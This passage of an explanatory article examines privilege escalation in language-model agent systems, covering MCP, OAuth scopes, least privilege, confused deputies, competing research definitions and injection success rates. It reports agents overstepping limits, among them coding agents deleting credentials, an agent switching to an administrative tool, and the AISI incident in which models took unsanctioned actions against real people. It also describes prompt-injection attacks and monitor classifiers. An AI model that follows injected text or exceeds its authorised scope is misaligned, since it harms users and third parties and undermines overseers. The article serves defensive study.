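# Privilege escalation in systems built around language models: connections, permissions and automation

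## How a language model comes to hold permissions

In computer security, privilege escalation is an action that exceeds what the acting party is entitled to do, such as a user with an ordinary account opening the payroll files or a guest changing a setting reserved for the administrator. With language models, the term also covers actions that exceed the assigned task. The problem arises because companies now connect models to mail, files, databases and payment systems, and let software carry out what the models propose. It rarely arose when models only produced text for people to read.

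An agent is a language model that works toward a user's goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is one operation the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox or making a payment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize what the latest emails say about an event and save the summary to a file. To do this, the agent may search the mailbox, retrieve messages and write to local storage, although the user did not specify any of those calls.

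Most of the difficulties arise even in an ordinary office assistant. A hypothetical one might grow in three stages. At first it only reads its user's calendar and answers questions about it. Later it also reads the user's mail and the firm's shared files, and drafts replies in its own window for the user to check and send. Finally, it sends mail, edits files and pays invoices without anyone reviewing these actions first.

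### The agent loop

Suppose that at stage two the user asks for a reply to a supplier who wants to know when to deliver. The application gives the model this request and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the parameters it takes. The model outputs text in a set format that names a tool, here the mail search, and fills in the supplier's name. An ordinary program, the client, reads that output, makes the call, adds the returned messages as text to the model's earlier input and runs the model again. The model may then pick a second tool to open the shared delivery schedule, and write the draft on the next pass. The loop stops when the model outputs an answer instead of another call.

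The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for a common standard that connects agents to tools, describes the same sequence. It calls such tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them based on the context and the user's prompts. The specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a call, and the protocol prescribes no particular form of user interaction.

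Results come back as text, so the supplier's email reaches the model through the same channel as the user's request. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although the text's author had no right to give one. A blanket rule against outside instructions would not work, because an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues instead distinguish prompt injection from legitimate instructions by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

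### Servers, tokens and scopes

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work between clients, which sit inside the user's application, and servers, which offer tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. When the maintainers published the current version in July 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same packages repeatedly, but a firm that sets up an office assistant today will very likely encounter MCP.

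A server's list of tools can change over time. The NSA warns that a server users have already approved can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without being approved again, and that users often never learn of the change.

Systems built around language models usually receive permissions as OAuth tokens. OAuth is an older standard from the era of web applications. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that a user who wanted one service to fetch something from another once had to give it their password. The service then had far more access than it needed, and the user could withdraw that access only by changing the password, which cut off every other service too. Under OAuth, someone who wants prints of photos stored online logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the printing company's request. The server then issues the company an access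 token, a string that represents a limited authorization with a set scope and lifetime.

A scope is a named permission. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses `files:read` and `files:write` as examples. If a client with a read-only token tries to write, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client can then request a new token. The specification tells it to include all the scopes it requested before, so that earlier operations keep working. Permissions therefore accumulate as the work goes on. An assistant that needed to edit one file on Monday may still be able to edit files on Friday, unless the token expires or someone removes some of its permissions.

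Some calls are made without any user's approval. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. The nearest equivalent in OAuth is what Hardt calls the client credentials grant, in which the program identifies itself and acts on its own behalf or under an arrangement made in advance. A nightly job that files invoices might run this way, with no one logged in.

### Whose permissions each call uses

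In practice, a language model can use every permission its client holds, because the client presents the token for whatever call the model selects. The model itself has no password and presents no token, so strictly speaking it holds no permissions.

At stage two of the office assistant, a mail search over a remote MCP server takes two hops. On the first hop, the client presents its token to the MCP server, which must check that the token was meant for it. This hop uses the permission the user approved. On the second hop, the MCP server contacts the mail service, and for this it needs another credential. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) points out that the MCP specification does not cover how the server gets this credential.

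If the second credential is a token tied to the user, the mail service will open only that user's mailbox. If it is a service account with access to every mailbox in the firm, the mail service will open any of them. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the risk rankings of the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a similar case in which a tool meant to read the current user's documents connects through a privileged account that can read everybody's. A program is called a confused deputy when a less privileged party causes it to misuse such authority.

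Under the MCP specification, servers that run on the user's own machine instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning whatever keys and logins somebody has already set up for programs there. Authorization is optional in MCP. According to the NSA, many implementations leave out authentication entirely, and those that include it often fail to distinguish permission to read a record from permission to delete it.

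### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. A permission is a form of access, such as reading as opposed to writing. Access control determines which principal has which permission over which object. The tutorial pictures it as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. In one of its examples, an airline reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight. One reason to withhold the list from reservation agents is to ensure that a request for it, from the police for instance, reaches the right level of management.

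The principle of least privilege, from the same paper, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." The first reason Saltzer and Schroeder give is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. These reasons apply even without an attacker, which is part of why the principle carries over to agents so readily.

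Least privilege, which limits a program to the permissions its job requires, is harder to apply to an agent because the agent's job isn't defined until the user types a request. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can request permissions to match, and a reviewer can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, and the agent should no longer be able to use the comment box. No one could have written either policy in advance, and by the time of the second request the agent has already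 read text from strangers on the issue page.

An OAuth grant is much coarser than that. Somebody chooses its scopes when connecting the service, usually before knowing what the tasks will be. The grant's footprint is the set of all operations it lets its holder perform, needed or not. Privilege escalation happens through the operations in the footprint that the task doesn't need.

### Excessive agency and the three factors

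OWASP calls that gap, or most of it, excessive agency. The 2025 entry defines it as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whether the cause is an attack, a badly worded request or something else. OWASP traces the vulnerability to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

The OWASP entry's own example resembles the office assistant. An application summarizes incoming mail, but the mail tool its developer picked can also send messages. A malicious email then leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers a remedy for each cause. The developer could remove the extra functionality by choosing a tool that only reads mail. The application could log in to the mail service with a read-only scope, so that the tool could still try to send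 but the service would refuse the call. Or the users could review each message and press "send" themselves. Any one of these would have stopped the forwarding in this example, but the first depends on the tool's code, the second on the mail service's check, and the third on the attention of a person who may be busy.

Practitioners now take the problem more seriously. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list this summer, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, with the same three causes. Prompt injection stayed first, although a ranking by raw incident counts would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but it is hard to check. In OWASP's announcement,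 Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that the experts' ranking and the incident record agree better for excessive agency than for any other risk on the list. Zenity backs the project, so he is not a neutral source.

OWASP's split leads to three factors that can vary separately: the number of connections, the breadth of the permissions, and the degree of automation (how much runs without human review). Breadth and automation correspond closely to OWASP's permissions and autonomy. The number of connections has no exact counterpart, because excessive functionality covers only functions the system does not need, and an assistant may have ten connections and need all of them. OWASP does note that the possible harm depends on which systems the application can reach.

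| Office assistant | Connections | Permissions | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | Calendar | Read | User reads the answers |
| Stage two | Calendar, mail, shared files | Read | User checks and sends each draft |
| Stage three | Calendar, mail, shared files, payments | Read, send, edit, pay | None before an action |

The step from one to two adds connections, but the assistant still cannot change anything. The step from two to three changes all three factors at once. Products tend to grow this way, and changing everything together makes it hard to tell afterwards which change caused an accident.

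### What deployed agents may do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own. It is based on public documents and letters to the developers, not on tests of how the agents behave. Only four developers sent substantive comments. The products have had nearly a year to change, so the counts are best taken as a rough guide.

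Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP. What an agent can do depends on its type. Browser agents click, type and navigate within whatever sites the user has logged in to. Agents that run in a terminal edit files and execute commands. Most of the business platforms update records in customer databases through connectors.

Approval rules vary just as much. Three of the terminal agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. ChatGPT Agent, for example, needs the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's browser Comet works on its own once the user has sent a request. Agents that businesses set up on HubSpot's platform need approval by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it.

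Six of the business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, can run agents that start on an event such as a new email and finish the task with no person involved. This is stage three of the office assistant, and it was already on sale in 2025. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products. They found none for four others that act autonomously, and on some business platforms the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

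## What counts as privilege escalation when the actor is a model

An agent can complete a task with no person involved and produce an outcome nobody wanted, even if every service it contacts accepts every call. The vocabulary security engineers use for programs that exceed their permissions only partly fits agents, because that vocabulary depends on somebody having written down what each party may do.

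### The classical kinds

Vertical escalation means gaining a higher level of privilege, as when an ordinary Linux user exploits a bug to gain the powers of root, the administrator account. In horizontal escalation, the user stays at the same level but gains access to something that belongs to another user at that level, such as their files. In collusion, two programs pool their permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, in which one app can read mail credentials and another can reach the internet, so together they can leak credentials that neither could leak alone.

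The confused deputy gets its name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, about eleven years later. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there, including the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite it, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost the billing information.

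Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own license to write in the directory. It had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Permission like this, which applies to whatever a program requests, is called ambient authority. The compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone added the license. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, since some users might have good reason to write in that directory. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Users could then pass the compiler only files they were already entitled to change. A user could also have destroyed the same records by accident, by typing the wrong name.

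Like the compiler, an agent can use its authority on behalf of a party that lacks it, and the agent has more parties to serve. This can happen because the agent's client attaches the same token to a call whether the user's request or a supplier's email led to it.

Agents also make something like collusion possible within a single program. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a sequence of tool calls that are each authorized but whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. For example, an assistant may be allowed to read the salary file for one purpose and write to an outside accountant for another. If it reads the file and then writes to the accountant, it can send salaries outside the firm, and a check that examines one call at a time would allow both calls. The definition is hard to apply because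 a list of permissions does not record what anyone intended.

### Measuring an action against the task

Ji and colleagues try to fill that gap by defining privilege escalation relative to the task. The set Θ (theta) contains every action the agents in the system could take, whether calling a tool or sending a message to another agent. For a user's request q, T_q is the minimal set of those actions that the request requires. An action τ_a (tau) by an agent a is a privilege escalation if τ_a ∉ T_q, meaning that it is not in that minimal set. The formal version adds a state S_i for each step between the request and the final answer, and one such action at any step is enough to count as privilege escalation.

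An action includes its arguments, which are the details the model fills in. For example, T_q may include sending a reply to the supplier but not sending the same text to another address.

At stage three, the office assistant can send mail and pay invoices without review. If the request q is to tell the supplier when to deliver, T_q might contain three actions: finding the supplier's message, opening the delivery schedule and sending the answer. If text in the supplier's email leads the assistant to forward a contract as well, the forwarding lies outside T_q. Paying the supplier's latest invoice would also lie outside T_q, even if the payment is due. Neither the mail service nor the bank would block these actions, because the account has permission for both. The main thing the definition adds to the classical kinds of privilege escalation is misuse that stays within the granted permissions.

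From the same model, Ji and colleagues derive five entry points for an attacker:

- direct prompt injection
- indirect prompt injection
- RAG poisoning (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, adds documents from a database to the model's input)
- confused deputy attacks through messages between agents
- unauthorized actions by unverified third-party agents

### Trouble with the minimal set

Ji and colleagues call T_q "oracle-defined", meaning that it is the answer an all-knowing judge would give. They acknowledge that T_q is often not known in advance, and their own defense, SEAgent, enforces rules about information flow instead of computing it.

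The imagined judge also knows where everything is, which an agent does not. An assistant that opens last year's delivery schedule before it finds this year's has made a call the request did not require, which strictly counts as escalation under the definition. The authority a task requires may also change as execution reveals new subgoals, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out. If the supplier's message mentions a changed order, the assistant may need the order file, which nobody could have known to include in T_q before reading the message. Some requests also have two equally short solutions, which makes it unclear which one is *the* minimal set.

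Helpful extras pose a different problem. Suppose a user asks the assistant to put a meeting in the calendar, and it also sets a reminder. Most users would be pleased or indifferent, but the definition puts the reminder in the same class as the forwarded contract and provides no basis for ranking one above the other.

A looser boundary avoids some of this. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare each action of an agent that writes and runs software with everything the prompt authorizes, "explicitly or implicitly". An action outside that set counts against the agent only if it changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. Opening the wrong schedule would no longer count. Whether the reminder counted would depend on how broadly one reads "implicitly". Qu and colleagues replace the oracle with boundaries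 set in advance for each of 500 test scenarios. When they had 50 samples labeled a second time, agreement reached 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but some verdicts remained open to dispute even with prepared scenarios and written boundaries.

The minimal set can also be too broad, because it depends only on the request, whether or not the user is entitled to make it. If a user asks for the contents of a colleague's mailbox, the request requires opening that mailbox, so that action belongs to T_q. Ji and colleagues clearly regard such cases as escalation, since in their smart-home tests they count it as escalation when a guest gets the agent to open the front door. The formula gives that result only when combined with the guest's own permissions, which brings back the older standard.

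*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines privilege escalation in terms of permissions. Its principals are the users and agents who can author information. An action escalates privilege if at least one principal whose information influenced it lacks permission for that action at the moment it runs. Under this definition, the reminder is not an escalation, since only the user influenced it and the user may edit the calendar. Opening the colleague's mailbox is an escalation, whatever account the assistant used. The definition excludes an attacker who misuses authority he already holds, which the paper openly accepts.

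Their definition can treat an ordinary reply as escalation. If the assistant answers the supplier and uses an order number from the supplier's email, the supplier has influenced the reply. The supplier presumably has no permission to send mail from the firm's account, so the reply would count as escalation unless the firm's rules provide for it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt concede that their approach can block legitimate tasks, and they guarantee safety but not usefulness.

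| What the assistant does | Exceeds the permissions of the account it uses? | Escalation for Ji and colleagues? | Escalation for Buckley and Schroeder de Witt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards a contract because the supplier's email told it to | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sets a reminder nobody asked for | No | Yes | No |
| Answers the supplier, using an order number from the supplier's email | No | No | Yes, unless the firm permits it |
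| Opens a colleague's mailbox through a service account, at the user's request | No | No | Yes |

The first column of answers shows what existing services check, and every answer in it is "no". The two research definitions agree only on the plain attack.

### Injection, excessive permission and overreach

Much writing about agents uses "privilege escalation" for several things that can occur separately. Prompt injection can cause escalation but does not always do so, since an injected instruction might only make a summary misleading, without any tool call. Excessive permission exists before the model takes any action. An assistant that was able to send mail for a year and never did had more permission than it needed, but it did not escalate its privileges.

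Overreach is an action outside the user's request that the agent takes without any attacker involved. Ji and colleagues include it in their definition of escalation, which covers an agent that independently takes an action outside T_q. But they limit the scope of their work with three assumptions: tools come from a trusted source; agents do not escalate unless adversarial input from outside prompts them; and an agent working alone is trustworthy, whereas third-party agents in a larger system may carry untrusted instructions. The second assumption removes overreach from the study. That is reasonable for a paper on attacks, but the assumption does not describe how agents behave.

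Qu and colleagues gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were trash, but another was the only copy of the login credentials for a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it. *SNARE* (2026), which covers 10,000 runs, found unauthorized extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. It looks for scenarios that bring out this behavior, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in daily use.

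*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a case closer to classical privilege escalation. A user asked an agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The agent first tried a standard tool, but after a temporary service failure it switched to an administrative tool that bypasses the usual enrollment rules. It moved up a level of privilege, as in vertical escalation, but nobody had attacked the system and the agent had access to the administrative tool from the start.

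Researchers disagree about how to classify overreach. Qu and colleagues call it an authorization problem, distinct from prompt injection and from escapes out of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as neither malicious nor "a policy violation in the traditional sense". Both descriptions can be true of the same action if the user did not authorize it and no written policy forbade it.

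Agents also overreach less often when their limits are in writing. Qu and colleagues ran pairs of scenarios whose prompts were identical except for a passage stating the authorized scope. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overreached in 0.0% of runs with the passage and 17.1% without it. The other models they tested this way showed increases of similar size when the passage was removed. They conclude that an agent given an explicit scope matches its actions to the text and stops inferring the boundary from the task. Stating the scope is therefore an easy precaution for deployers, but tests with carefully stated limits may be of little help in predicting how agents behave for users who state none.

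### Granted access, unintended use

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

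AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse. None of the agents tried to escape the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The limits on what they were allowed to do online were incomplete. In its technical report, quoted in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI conceded that the agents were not "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended scope. Agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt cannot fully explain their behaviour.

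One answer is that this was not privilege escalation. AISI opened the connection, the agents used it, and no access check failed. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt and concluded that the models "didn't break any rules" and had found loopholes in them. The programmer Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network, but found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the unrestricted network and disabled classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses "unauthorized actions" for AISI's case and "unauthorized access" for other incidents, in which a misconfiguration had put models online. An advantage of this answer is that it reserves the term for boundaries that somebody can identify and keeps attention on whoever granted the access.

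The argument for the opposite answer is that AISI could open a network connection but could not grant authority over the strangers at the other end, because it had none itself. Schneier's reading covers the rules in AISI's prompt, but GitHub's terms of service also applied. GitHub, the software platform involved, confirmed that some of the actions violated those terms. AISI itself places the incident among cases of agents that take "unintended action beyond their authorised scope".

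The formal definitions do not settle whether these actions count as privilege escalation. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, all 19 are escalations, because the challenge had an intended solution inside the simulated network and T_q therefore contains nothing aimed at real people. But Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate only when an adversary prompts them, which would exclude all 19. Under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's definition, the answer depends largely on whether one applies AISI's access rules or GitHub's.

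Later evidence weakens the defense that the agents merely lacked an instruction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) placed the model in simulated copies of the evaluation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Saying that an action would harm people is not quite the same as saying that it is unauthorized, but in an exercise confined to a simulated network, a model that can identify real victims has most of the information it needs to see that they are out of bounds.

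*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) calls the actions "overreach", which is the least disputable label. They were also escalation if judged against the task, but not if judged against the access that AISI had configured. The second answer should not reassure anyone who runs agents, because it means only that the configured access was far wider than the job required.

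The choice of standard affects where people look for a remedy. In October, AISI (2026) treated the failure to respect limits as a problem of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended, and held that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. It is now adding fine-grained network controls and will require a specific justification each time internet access is granted. Under those controls, an agent that tried the same thing would be blocked, and getting past the block would clearly be privilege escalation.

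## Why a model's judgement cannot serve as the access check

AISI could have left the network open and relied on its agents to work out which machines were out of bounds. A firm does much the same when it gives its office assistant broad permissions and trusts the model to use only those each task needs. In both cases the model's judgement serves as the access check. Security engineers have had a standard for access checks since 1972, and a language model does not meet most of that standard's requirements.

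### Three requirements from 1972

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports a panel's conclusions on how to do this when one of the users might be hostile. Such a user already has an account, so a barrier around the system would not stop them. Something inside the system has to limit each program to the files and devices its user is allowed to access.

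The panel proposed a reference monitor, a check outside the controlled program that compares every access with a list of what the user may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Every access must pass through it.
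- No program may be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough that people can analyze and test it completely.

A check that programs can alter is worthless. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they must also be protected from alteration and shown to work in every case. If nobody can establish that the check itself works in every case, there is no basis for certifying the system.

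Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write anything elsewhere, the program called the operating system, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system did not itself qualify as the check, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

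### How a model measures up

A model can act as the access check in two ways. The agent can restrict its own calls, following its training and instructions, or a second model can review those calls before they run.

When an agent polices itself, not every action is checked, because no separate step compares its calls with a list. Its instructions can say when to stop and ask, but the agent may fail to follow them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. A written policy required the agent to get the user's approval before steps such as making purchases. The policy cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy is clearly worth having, but both models still made some transactions without approval.

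A reviewing model does better on this requirement, because ordinary software can send it the calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that examines tool calls and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The user's permission rules apply first, so a call that a narrow rule allows can skip the classifier. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a second model examines certain commands that would run outside a preset sandbox.

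Even a reviewer that receives every call may not be able to tell what a call does. Some browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a click at a given point on the screen might open a message or pay an invoice. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write security policies at the level of clicks and keystrokes.

The second requirement, that no program can tamper with the check, is harder for a model to meet. In Anderson's design, a program can request access but cannot edit the list that determines whether access is granted. A model's decision, however, depends on all the text in its input, which for the office assistant includes the supplier's email. An outsider can seldom change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, but he can influence its decision through that text. A reviewer that sees only the user's request and the proposed call is less exposed,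 though the call's arguments may still contain the supplier's words.

Large language models are far bigger than GCOS, which was already too big at a few hundred thousand instructions. They have billions of weights, and nobody can tell from those weights what a model will do with a particular email. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy correctly, and they ask the reader to imagine memory protection built on a hardware switch that works only with some probability. An operator can make a model's output more repeatable by turning off random sampling, but that does not show how the model will handle inputs that nobody has tried.

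### The argument from the National Cyber Security Centre

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 through a comparison with databases. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, begins with SQL injection, an attack in which text that a visitor types into a web page runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text. This works because a database engine processes commands and data differently.

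David C's first premise is that a language model does not distinguish instructions from data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, and they can mark outside text as data or try to detect malicious passages. In his view, all these methods impose the distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it.

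David C infers from this that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. For the Tymshare compiler, Hardy proposed tying each permission to the file it was for. David C sees no equivalent repair for a model that cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is following.

The system's design has to limit the remaining risk. Developers should assume that an attacker might be able to use any tool the model can call, and should constrain the system's actions with ordinary code. David C likes a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. Under this rule, once the office assistant had opened the supplier's email, it could do only what the supplier is allowed to do. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a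 language model.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "no built-in boundary" to "no possible repair". Without a boundary, there is no guarantee that a model will resist an attack, but that doesn't determine how often attacks succeed, and somebody may yet build a model with such a boundary. David C hedges here too, saying only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. His design advice holds either way, since it requires only that current models come without a guarantee.

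### How far success rates have fallen

Attack success rates have fallen sharply, and a developer might argue that a guarantee matters little if attacks almost never work. In OpenAI's internal tests with instructions planted in third-party content, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so failures fell from about one in 27 attempts to one in 480.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic published the results in August.

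| Model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each |
| Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic paid for the test and its products performed best, which is a reason for some caution. But Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic and tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, which gave OpenAI's model no obvious disadvantage. Both agents used browser tools that Trajectory Labs built, so the test did not cover the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication, which could change the results.

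The second row of the table matters more than the first. If that average covers the same three Claude models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly everything with auto mode off, so this test can show little about what auto mode adds. Willison readily accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result.

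Newer results are good but not perfect. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI's September system card gives an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The arithmetic of repeated decisions

Even a small error rate makes at least one error likely over enough decisions. If a model errs with probability p on each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one error in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.5%, this is 39% at 100 decisions and 99% at 1,000. With the 0.21% failure rate that OpenAI measured for Astra, it would be 19% and 88%.

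Here n includes only decisions that carry the risk in question, which for prompt injection means encounters with hostile text. Most mail isn't hostile, so an assistant that reads one firm's correspondence may take a long time to encounter 100 attacks, whereas an agent that answers the public could encounter them quickly.

Zero successes in 720 attempts do not show that p is zero. The 95% upper bound on p is the error rate at which a clean result would still occur one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.4%. A model with a perfect score could therefore still have about a 98% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 similar attacks.

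This bound also treats the 720 attempts as independent, although they came from only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If the repeats of a scenario always agree, the test contains just 72 independent observations. The equation becomes (1 − p)⁷² = 0.05, and the bound rises to about 4%. The appropriate bound is probably between the two.

Older figures suggest that the outcomes of repeated attacks on a model can be strongly correlated. VentureBeat reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on a system the model operated through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach that rate. This is probably because some attacks work quickly on a given model while others hardly ever do. In a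 restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so an error rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### An attacker who picks the cases

The formula and the bounds assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. Let e(x) be the probability that the model errs on input x. A benchmark estimates the average of e(x) over the scenarios its designers chose. An attacker looks for an input where e(x) is close to 1, and if he finds one, a low average offers no protection. His attempts are also not independent, because he can learn from each failure and reuse a successful attack on every agent that runs the same model.

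The measured success rate of prompt injection depends on who is attacking. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and compared it with human testers on the same kind of prompt injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The human results alone would have made the model look far safer than it was. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, one reason automated search is so effective is that models work with continuous numerical representations, in which optimization methods can efficiently find inputs that look harmless but lead to a violation.

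Anderson had the same complaint about "tiger teams", the specialists who tried to break into computers to test them. Their results depended heavily on who was on the team. If a team failed to get in, the only justified conclusion was that the system's security was unknown.

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from August in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger got an outsider's code to run on the user's machine in up to 80% of attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode. The user had asked only for a summary of a web page, but the agent had permission to run commands on the machine. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behavior was working as designed. Rehberger also co-wrote the paper by Christodorescu and colleagues, so the two sources are not fully independent.

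Willison (2026) relays a reader's observation that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed a malicious instruction from the site. The attack belonged to a different class from the 72 scenarios, so it doesn't refute the zero in Trajectory Labs' results, but attackers can use either class. Willison also reports that in a few runs the agent detected the compromise and tried to stop the harmful process, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

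### People and ordinary programs make mistakes too

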